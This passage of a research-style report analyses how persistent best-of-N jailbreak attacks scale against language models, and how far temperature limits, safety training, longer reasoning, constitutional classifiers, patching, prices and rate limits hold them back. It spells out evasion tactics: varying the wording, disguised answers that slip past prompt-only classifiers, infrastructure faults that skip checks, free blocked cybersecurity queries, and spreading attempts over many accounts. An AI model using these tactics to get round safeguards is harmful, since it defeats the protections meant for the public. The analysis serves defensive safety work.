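In a smaller run on 30 requests, with four chosen versions of each, the measured success rate was 3.1% at temperature 0.5, 5.6% at temperature 1 and 9.8% at temperature 1.5. These differences are small compared with the roughly 40-fold difference that safety training made on Qwen2.5 7B.

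### Temperature zero still leaves the wording

The formula is wrong near temperature zero. It predicts that every attempt fails as the temperature approaches zero, because dividing any wording barrier by a tiny T makes it enormous. But at temperature 0, some versions of a harmful request still get a harmful answer from real models, because the most likely tokens form one.

When Hughes and colleagues reran their best-of-N attack at temperature 0, it still worked on every model they tested. For text attacks with up to 10,000 attempts, the success rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus. The largest fall was on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the rate dropped 27.7 points from 50%. Resending the unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 0 helped the attacker very little.

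These results make sense if each new wording acts as a new random sample. Suppose one version in 1,000 leads to a harmful answer at temperature 0. An attacker who resends a failed version gets the same answer, but one who sends a new random version has a 0.1% chance of success each time, the same as if the randomness came from sampling. Temperature 0 therefore makes a large difference only to an attacker who can't or doesn't vary the text, as in the fixed-wording runs by Angell and colleagues.

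A low temperature also makes some successful texts more reusable. Hughes and colleagues resent texts that had already worked. At temperature 0, these split into texts that nearly always worked again, which are worth keeping and sharing, and texts that nearly never did. The average repeat success rate hardly changed. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 46% at temperature 1 and 52% at temperature 0.

Even at temperature 0, commercial models can give different answers to identical text. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. The order may change from one run to the next because providers split a model's calculations across many chips and process many customers' queries together. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one comes first,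 and the rest of the answer may then differ. Hughes and colleagues saw this variation in the APIs they tested but judged that it contributed little to the attack compared with changes in wording.

A provider could remove the rounding differences by making its servers perform every calculation in a fixed order, though this would probably slow them down. An attacker could then no longer get a new result by resending the same text, but could still try changing the text, for example by misspelling a word.

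### Who can still set the temperature

Customers mostly can't choose the temperature on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave it out, along with top_p and top_k, two settings that limit which tokens the model can choose. Anthropic had removed all three settings by Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models.

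According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting unless they have switched reasoning off. They can switch it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they cannot set the temperature of the last two at all. A developer who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 received an error message saying that the model supported only the default value of 1, as quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

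Fixing the temperature at 1 is a weak defence. It stops an attacker from raising the temperature, but Biroli's formula implies that going from 1 to 1.5 would increase average p by at most half for an attacker who varies the wording. Hughes and colleagues ran their main attack at a temperature of 1, so fixing it there would leave the randomness in that attack unchanged. To get the protection of a lower temperature, a provider would have to lower it for every customer.

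Ordinary users lose some control. In the same forum thread, a developer explains that low temperatures were useful for classification and judgement tasks, where the most likely answer is better than a random alternative, and for writing code without errors. Someone who relied on temperature 0 to make a test repeatable now needs another method, such as running the test several times.

The restriction has also affected safety software. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, can use a language model to check whether an input or output is acceptable, and it ran these checks at a temperature of 0.001 to keep the results consistent. Pouyanpi (2025), in *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models*, reported that the checks failed with an error on OpenAI's reasoning models, which accepted only a temperature of 1. The fix was to stop sending the temperature setting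 to those models. This lets the checks run, but their results are now sampled too, so random variation in the checks can also help an attacker who keeps trying.

### Circuit breakers and the slope

Most published comparisons of safety training report a single success rate, which is not enough to tell whether training shifted the curve or changed its slope. In an early exception, the best-of-N study, Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to several models and described the slopes as similar for many of them, while the intercepts differed a lot. That would mean the companies' different training methods mainly shifted the curve. But the slopes were not identical, since the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the same data differed by nearly a factor of two.

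Circuit breakers may have changed the slope of the curve as well as shifting it. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breakers, compared with 94% on an ordinary Llama model. In an online discussion of the study, Hughes said that circuit breaking "changes the exponent a bit". Hughes contrasted this with many-shot jailbreaking, where training a model on examples of the attack had left the slope unchanged, although the two slopes are only loosely comparable.

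The evidence for a change of slope is weak. The ordinary Llama 3 8B is the only model whose curve Schaeffer and colleagues could not describe with a power law, so it has no single exponent to compare against. Its curve flattened at large N partly because the researchers counted a request as unbroken whenever a human reviewer overruled the judge.

Another result suggests that circuit breakers do something different from ordinary safety training. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by how many attempts each one took. The rankings for most pairs of models were similar, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8, but the circuit-breaker model's correlations with the others were only 0.3 to 0.5. A uniform offset would not have changed the order, so circuit breakers changed which requests were hard as well as the average difficulty.

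### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can use some of those steps to check a request against their safety rules. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes attacks fail. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and gave them no extra training against the attacks.

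In one set of experiments, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make them give a specific wrong answer, such as 42. Another language model wrote the attacks and revised them after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. When the models did enough reasoning, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. The same happened in tests where the researchers planted instructions in web pages that the model was reading.

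On harmful requests, however, the automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute much of this to the grading. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, leaving a general question that the model's rules allowed it to answer, and the judge still counted the answer as a success. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about whether reasoning protects against clearly forbidden requests. It does show that reasoning is a limited defence, because a model that applies its rules perfectly will still answer whatever they permit.

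The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers averaged 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks developed at other levels worked 36% of the time on the lowest level and 19% on the highest.

The doubling in attempts needed is consistent with a small offset, but these data can't establish the shape of the curve. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, and the researchers did not fit an exponent. The automated attacks stopped after 25 attempts, and even if those attempts were independent, a request that survived all of them could still have a success rate of 11% per attempt. The fall towards zero came from increasing the amount of reasoning at a fixed number of attempts, so it does not show what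 would happen over thousands of attempts with a fixed amount of reasoning.

Best-of-N attacks on reasoning models have been tested with many more attempts. Hughes reported that 3,000 attempts per request broke 69.2% of requests on o1-mini, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering. If o1-mini's curve were only shifted and had the same exponent as GPT-4o mini's (0.49), o1-mini would require about 13 times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. But Hughes also described o1-mini's curve as similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which is shallower than GPT-4o mini's, and this hints at a lower exponent. The two OpenAI models differ in training as well as reasoning, so the comparison cannot show which was responsible.

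Later work suggests one way reasoning could change the slope. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and that training on attacked data increases the benefit. Its explanation is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If the same pattern held between requests, reasoning would cut success rates most on the requests that were already hardest to break, which would widen the spread of success rates and lower the exponent. Testing this would take thousands of attempts per request at several fixed levels of reasoning, with a separate curve for each level.

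More reasoning can also make a model easier to attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust too when the attacker could not see the intermediate steps, but less robust when the attacker could. A model may work through harmful details before deciding to refuse, and the longer it reasons, the more of those details it may reveal. A provider that relies on reasoning as a defence therefore has to hide the steps or screen them as carefully as the answer.

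Extra reasoning doesn't help in every case either. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in the typical case. In some of these, the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. They also found that an attacker could make a model reason less, and that this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Since the provider can see how long a model has reasoned, it can flag unusually short runs.

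Current models resist this to some extent. Anthropic's guide says that Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction to answer without deliberating, but that Fable 5.2 kept reasoning despite such an instruction at medium effort or above. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers, including attackers, choose a lower effort level through an API setting. Any protection that depends on long reasoning is therefore limited by the lowest level the provider allows. To strengthen it, a provider would need to raise that minimum for risky requests or accounts and pay for the extra computing.

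## How much do classifiers help when the attacker can retry?

Safety training, temperature and longer reasoning all change the model itself. A classifier is a separate system, so a prompt that gets past the model's refusals does not disable the classifier. Anthropic made this point in June 2026, according to SecurityWeek, after a researcher shared what looked like jailbroken answers from Claude Fable 5.

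How much a classifier helps against thousands of attempts depends on whether it repeats its mistakes. If it misses the same requests every time, an attacker gains little by retrying.

### How a production system works

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. It trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

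In that system, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer, but neither checked the two together. Attackers exploited this by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble, or by having the model answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer alongside the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the pair because a larger model had to read every answer.

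The production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a linear probe to reduce computation. As a model writes, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

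Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score an answer that is still unfinished. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph and only later differ. Ordinary training would push the probe towards an uncertain score on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the score over 16 tokens and give each position t in the text a weight in training of

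w_t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^z over all positions)

where z_t is the averaged score. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which makes sense because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

The probe screens all traffic. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

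final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On this scale, higher scores mean harm is more likely, and zero means even odds. A probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −2 combine to 1.3, so the classifier can offset some of the probe's false alarms.

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it affect users, a setup called a shadow deployment. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That figure includes any harmful queries, so the rate of false refusals may be lower. The system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

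Combining the scores also makes the system harder to beat. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and the classifier's scores on recorded jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two classifiers, so one can catch some of what the other misses. But an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier, so the system's chance of missing an attack on any given request is at least the probe's chance of failing to escalate it.

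### What 198,000 attempts found

Anthropic red-teamed each version by inviting people to attack it and find its weaknesses, with bounties of up to $35,000. Participants looked for a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

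| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Relative cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

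Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No strategy produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

The low cost is much better established than the gain in robustness. At the rate for separate input and output classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding at most one would still have been about 12%. Anthropic also changed half of the questions, the bounty rules and the guarded model between the first row and the last.

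The bounty for the two-stage system had also ended without anyone finding a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production system may have similar weaknesses that 198,000 attempts did not reveal.

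One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean each attempt had a 0.0005% chance of success, because the bounty counted only strategies that worked on most of the questions. Someone who wanted one answer might have succeeded many times without adding to that count. Participants also learned from their failures, so their chances changed over time. Once someone has found a working strategy, the next attempt with it may have a 50% chance of success.

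The result therefore gives no point on an ASR@N curve. Eight questions are too few to show how widely difficulty varies, and that variation sets the exponent. Measuring the curve would require running a fixed attack repeatedly on a few hundred requests and counting the successes on each. The bounty instead measures how hard it is for motivated people to find a reusable method. They made about 114 attempts an hour. A script could make that many in a minute, so the hours they spent are a poor guide to how long an automated search would take.

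Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Used alone, it let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. This is an average over old attacks, so it doesn't show whether the same request would get through again or whether any request would eventually get through.

### Do the misses repeat?

Zhang and colleagues tested the SAGE self-check and the separate LlamaGuard 3 classifier on Gemma 2 9B, using one fixed prompt for each of 100 requests and sending it 100 times. SAGE stopped more individual attempts, but the attacker eventually succeeded on about as many requests as with LlamaGuard 3. The table compares those totals with the number expected if every attempt at every request had the same, independent chance of success.

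| Defence | Attempts that succeeded | Requests lost if failures were independent | Requests actually lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.23% | 21 | 12 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 4.44% | 99 | 10 |

The classifier tended to fail repeatedly on the same requests. Each request that got past it at least once did so about 44 times, compared with about two for SAGE. This difference fits SAGE's design, which samples a new safety verdict on every attempt, and it is why Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate, deterministic check.

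"Stopped" here means only that an attempt produced no harmful answer. LlamaGuard blocked 92.5% of attempts, and Gemma gave no harmful answer on another 3%. SAGE only adds instructions to the prompt, so its effect depends on how the model follows them. With SAGE in place, Gemma and Qwen2.5 7B refused in 97% of responses. Llama 3.1 8B refused in only 33%, often writing a long analysis of the request instead. SelfDefend, which screens with a separate model, blocked between 81% and 82% of attempts for each of the three models. A provider that screens separately can therefore replace the main model without changing how often the screen blocks a given set of prompts.

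Checking the answer in a separate call is not enough by itself. LLM Self Defense makes a second call to the same model to check whether the finished answer is harmful. It failed on 88 of 100 requests with Llama, 58 with Gemma and 97 with Qwen. With the temperature at 0, it still failed on 43, 31 and 77.

The advantage of a fixed verdict also shrinks when the attacker changes the text. Zhang and colleagues recorded which attempts LlamaGuard let through to Llama 3.1 8B, before the model answered. With one fixed, disguised prompt per request, LlamaGuard let through 13.2% of attempts, but these came from only 14 requests, on which it let the prompt through nearly every time. With random changes to the characters in a plain request, it let through only 2.6% of attempts, but at least one attempt got through on 53 requests. If the misses had been fully independent at that rate, at least one attempt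 would have got through on about 93 requests.

LlamaGuard's misses on varied text are therefore only partly independent. The other 47 requests never got through, but by the rule of three, each could still have a pass rate of up to 3%. After getting past the classifier, the attacker also needed the model to give a harmful answer, which happened for 16 of the 53 requests that got through.

The next table shows how many of 100 requests ended in a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B within 100 attempts.

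| What the attacker sent | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request, unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| The plain request with random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| A new paraphrase each time | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| One fixed, disguised prompt | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| A new paraphrase each time, disguised | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE's results depend mostly on whether the request is disguised, while LlamaGuard's depend mostly on whether the wording changes. Paraphrasing helped attackers much more than random character changes did against LlamaGuard, but random character changes helped more against a different classifier. Rewording a request gives the attacker another chance only if it changes something that classifier is sensitive to.

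Zhang and colleagues tried to undo the variation before screening by standardising the characters, capitalisation and spacing in each prompt. The random changes still left 100 different texts per request, so the classifier faced as many separate tries as before.

These results come from four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the fullest comparisons cover only the smaller ones. One automated judge graded the answers, and the researchers had checked it against a single person's labels on 100 responses, none from a best-of-N attack. Many of the successes were also mild. In the main test of SAGE on Llama, 67 requests led to an answer the judge counted as harmful, but only 24 led to one with practically useful details. The drawbacks of a separate check, including those for harmless users, have not been measured. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining SAGE with a classifier, since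 the two fail on different attacks, but they did not test the combination against disguised prompts with varied wording, which beat each one on its own.

### Why checking the answer can hold

An attacker can word a question in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain much the same information each time. A classifier that checks the answer may therefore give the same verdict however the attacker phrases the prompt. If it reliably recognises the dangerous information, it will block the request no matter how many times the attacker tries. Random misspellings in the prompt do not help the attacker, because the model usually still answers in ordinary language.

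The argument fails if the attacker can also change the form of the answer. Attackers beat Anthropic's first system this way, using disguised answers. A classifier can recognize a disguised answer more easily if it reads the whole exchange, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities in red-teaming fell by about half when Anthropic switched to classifying whole exchanges.

Disguise also makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without them, but only 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who needs many correct answers may therefore get past the classifier and still end up with useless instructions. However, one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, so a better disguise might reduce it even less.

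Checking the answer also brings back some randomness, because the verdict can change when an attacker resends a prompt. A prompt that passed a fixed input check will pass again, but the model writes a new answer and the probe reads new activations. If some harmful versions of the answer score below the threshold, repeated attempts can eventually produce one. To cap the attacker's success regardless of the number of retries, the classifier must catch every version of the answer that would be useful to them.

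Some harm cannot be detected from the text of an exchange, however accurate the classifier, because an honest security tester and a criminal can send the same words and need the same answer. Anthropic points out that professional testers carry out many of the same tasks as criminals, such as developing exploits and gaining access to systems by unexpected means. The difference is who is doing the work and whether they have permission. Fable 5 blocks these tasks for everyone until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known, legitimate users.

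Faults in the surrounding software can also undo a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks. If a fault lets one exchange in 10,000 skip the classifier, whatever its content, an attacker who tries any request 10,000 times has at least a 63% chance of getting it past the classifier. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by treating an unreadable classifier verdict as a block. A provider that does the same keeps the protection, but its users lose service when the classifier fails.

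### The price of a strict threshold

The simplest way to miss fewer attacks is to block at a lower score, but this also blocks more harmless exchanges. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the classifier initially misses 1% of harmful exchanges and blocks 0.05% of harmless ones.

| Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges blocked | Blocked per million harmless exchanges | Attempts needed, if misses are independent |
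|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 500 | Baseline |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5,800 | 10 times as many |
| 0.01% | 2.9% | 29,000 | 100 times as many |

The provider blocks these extra harmless exchanges every day, while the attacker pays for extra attempts only during an attack. If each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, forcing the attacker to make ten times as many may not justify blocking over 5,000 more harmless exchanges per million. A better classifier, whose two curves overlap less, can lower both error rates together.

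Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company blocked almost everything in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were.

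Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains the choice. The company judged that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart, and sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Anthropic therefore added a wide "safety margin" of content that the classifier blocks even though it is very likely harmless.

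Besides lowering the average miss rate, a wide margin may make a classifier's verdicts more consistent when an attacker rewords a request and tries again. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology only has to recognise the subject, which rewording usually doesn't change. A narrow classifier has to separate dangerous biology from similar harmless work, so small changes in framing are more likely to alter its verdict. Anthropic has not published a test of whether broad classifiers are more consistent across rewordings.

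For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. Everyday health questions and classroom biology now mostly go through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is still unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement includes no attack success rates for either version.

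A block inconveniences users less than a flat refusal, because they still get an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic also tells them when this happens, which lets an honest user rephrase the question or choose another tool but shows an attacker which attempts the classifier caught. Hiding the block would deny attackers that information, but it would also reduce trust. Anthropic initially hid its separate safeguards against using Fable 5 for frontier AI development, then made them visible and apologised after criticism (Fortune, 2026).

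The safety margin may have to widen again as models become more capable. Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at it, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. Even so, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

### Patching while the attack continues

A provider can also change the classifier after seeing an attack succeed. If an attacker has made thousands of attempts to find a prompt that works half the time, a patch that blocks the prompt forces the attacker to search again, though with whatever the first search revealed about the defence.

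*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works when the defender has seen one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model generated up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and the researchers trained an input classifier on those attacks and harmless queries. They set the threshold so that the refusal rate stayed the same as before.

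The average success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants that the defender had not seen. Across both groups of attacks, the generated examples cut the average success rate from 12% to about 1.3%. Search patterns written to match the text of known attacks also worked well on the original strategies, but they lost more of their effect on the variants.

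The gap between 240 and 15 matters a great deal to an attacker who can retry. If a prompt works half the time, a project that needs twenty separate answers takes about 40 attempts before the patch. If the patch cuts the chance of success by a factor of 240 for every request, the project takes about 9,600 attempts. An attacker who switches to a variant, for which the factor is only 15, needs about 600. But the patch may not affect every request equally. If the patched classifier blocks most requests on every attempt and consistently misses a few, some of the twenty answers may be out of reach.

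After Amazon reported a Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If the remaining 1% were random, an attacker who kept using the technique would get through about once in 100 attempts.

The speed of a patch matters as much as its quality. If an attacker takes S hours on average to find a working method, and the provider takes D hours to notice and block it, the attacker has a working method for a fraction D/(S + D) of the time. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took 30 hours to find. At that rate, the attacker has a working method about 44% of the time if the provider takes a day to block each one, and about 3% if it takes an hour. This assumes that each search takes as long as the last. Searches could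 take longer as the provider closes the easy gaps, or less time as the attacker learns how the defence works.

When a defence never changes, only the attacker learns from repeated attempts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested fixed defences against attackers that adapt over repeated interactions. A guard that had almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted to it.

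*CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system that writes new detection rules for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Attackers got up to five tries at rewriting each of 113 blocked attacks, and learned after each try only whether the defence had caught it. They got 38 past the rules, and another round of rule-writing then quickly closed the gaps. In 50 of the 113 cases, evasion was impossible because the new rules matched text the attack needed to reach its target. A patch lasts longest when it matches something the attacker cannot give up. For the same reason, checking an answer can work better than checking a prompt.

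Automatic patching gives attackers something new to exploit. *CAITLYN* considers an attacker who submits fake attack samples to a shared library of rules, so that the defence starts blocking harmless content or letting real attacks through. Providers therefore have to check examples before training on them, which takes time. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained on only one month of data became less accurate over the next nine. Regularly retraining a detector on its own labels avoided most of the human labelling, but this worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly. They would not change slowly if an attacker ran thousands of deliberate variations in an afternoon.

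Patching also depends on the provider noticing a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can detect harmful answers only after the user has received them. They conclude that rapid response suits misuse that requires a long series of answers, because the provider can step in before the attacker has them all. The patch comes too late if a single answer can do serious damage.

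## Can rate limits and prices make thousands of attempts too expensive?

Patching a classifier lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Prices and rate limits don't change that chance, but they make each attempt require money or time. Since nearly all of a persistent attacker's attempts fail, their effectiveness depends on how much money or time each failed attempt requires.

### The price of one success

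If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average and spends c/p. About 37% of attackers would need more than 1/p attempts and about 5% would need more than 3/p, so an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success would need to budget about three times the average.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 500-token prompt costs an attacker 0.4 cents, and a full answer of 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents. A 50-token refusal costs only 0.2 cents, so a failed attempt costs 0.6 cents in total. Customers who can wait pay half price by submitting queries in batches.

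| Per-attempt success rate (p) | Expected attempts | Cost if every attempt gets a full-length answer | Cost if failures are short refusals | Short refusals, batch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $4.40 | $0.64 | $0.32 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $440 | $60 | $30 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | $44,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |

A model that refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 therefore costs about $60 to break on a given request. If the model reasons for 500 tokens before refusing, each failed attempt costs 2.6 cents, which raises the cost of a success to about $260 at the same refusal rate.

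Batches suit a best-of-N attack because later attempts don't depend on the results of earlier ones, but the attacker pays for the whole batch even if an early attempt succeeds.

Attackers who put the same long text before every attempt get a further discount. Anthropic stores text it has recently processed and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it with Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price. This cuts the cost of including a 10,000-token text from 8 cents per attempt to 0.2 cents.

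The formula c/p applies to a single request. A set of requests that differ in difficulty may have no meaningful average cost per success. If the failure share follows a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, the average of 1/p is infinite, because the hardest requests dominate it. The cost of the next success is a more useful measure. The table shows it for the earlier worked example (a Beta distribution with an exponent of 0.4), assuming the attacker drops each request once it succeeds and pays 0.6 cents per failure.

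| Stage of the attack, in attempts per request | ASR at the end | Attempts per new success | Cost per new success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 74% | 54 | $0.36 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 89% | 840 | $5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 96% | 8,300 | $50 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 98% | 83,000 | $500 |

Each stage makes a new success about ten times as expensive. An attacker who will accept any success stops after the first stage and pays almost nothing. Prices become a burden only for an attacker who needs one of the last few requests.

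### Paying someone to check the answers

The attacker also has to find the success among thousands of failures. An automated judge can discard most refusals, but a person still has to read whatever it flags. If the judge catches every real success and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, and each flagged response costs h to check, the labour per success is about

h × (1 + f/p)

In Biroli's human audit, the better of two judges wrongly flagged about six in every 10,000 responses. If a skilled reader takes five minutes per response and earns $60 an hour, h is $5. The labour of checking then costs about $5 per success when p is 1%, $35 when p is 0.01%, and $3,000 when p is 0.0001%, which is half the cost of the queries at that rate.

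Labour costs vary far more between attackers than token prices do. A criminal who wants a working software exploit can run each candidate against a test machine, which costs very little and doesn't require anyone to read the output. Someone without training in biology may be unable to tell a correct laboratory protocol from a plausible wrong one, and may discover the mistake only after weeks of failed work. If a quarter of the harmful answers are accurate, every cost in the first table quadruples, and this attacker still can't tell which answers are accurate.

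### When failures are free

If a classifier blocks an attempt before the model writes anything, the customer pays at most for the prompt. Under the billing rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, which cover Fable 5.1 and several other models, a customer pays for the prompt if a classifier blocks it for biology, but pays nothing if a classifier blocks it for cybersecurity before any output. If the classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the prompt and the part already written.

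Anthropic says it charges for these early refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and does so only in categories where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for them in cybersecurity, which spares honest programmers from paying for the classifier's mistakes but also helps attackers. If the same rules apply to Fable 5.2, a million blocked biology prompts of 500 tokens each would cost $4,000 at its prices, and a million blocked cybersecurity prompts would cost nothing.

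A provider could instead charge a penalty for each blocked query. A $1 penalty would add $10,000 to the cost of 10,000 blocked attempts. The same penalty would average a twentieth of a cent per query across all customers at the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5. Most customers would never pay it, but a toxicologist or a security tester might pay it every day.

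Falling prices weaken every defense that relies on cost. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, Opus 4.8 costs $5 and $25, and the newer Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. At these prices, ten thousand short refusals cost about $112 on Opus 4.1 and $30 on Opus 5.5, which is 3.75 times less. Three or four more drops of that size would cancel the benefit, in dollar terms, of a filter that misses 1% of attacks. Anthropic's top models are getting cheaper too. *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of Fable 5.1 as $10 and $50, a quarter more than Fable 5.2 costs.

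### How rate limits turn attempts into time

A rate limit restricts how much a customer can use the API in a given period. Anthropic sets its limits for each organisation and raises them as the organisation moves up usage tiers. These are the standard limits for Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

| Tier | Queries per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
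|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million | 300,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 4 million | 800,000 | $200,000 |

The allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 queries a minute may work as one query a second. The limit a customer reaches first caps the rate of attempts. With 500-token prompts, a Start account reaches the input limit at 1,000 attempts a minute if the replies are 50-token refusals, but reaches the output limit at 100 attempts a minute if they are 1,000-token answers.

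The next table shows how long an attack takes at those rates, excluding the time the model needs to answer. The times for an attacker with 100 accounts are based on dividing the attempts equally among them.

| Attack | Start, 1 account | Start, 100 accounts | Scale, 1 account | Scale, 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 attempts, short refusals | 10 minutes | Seconds | About a minute | Seconds |
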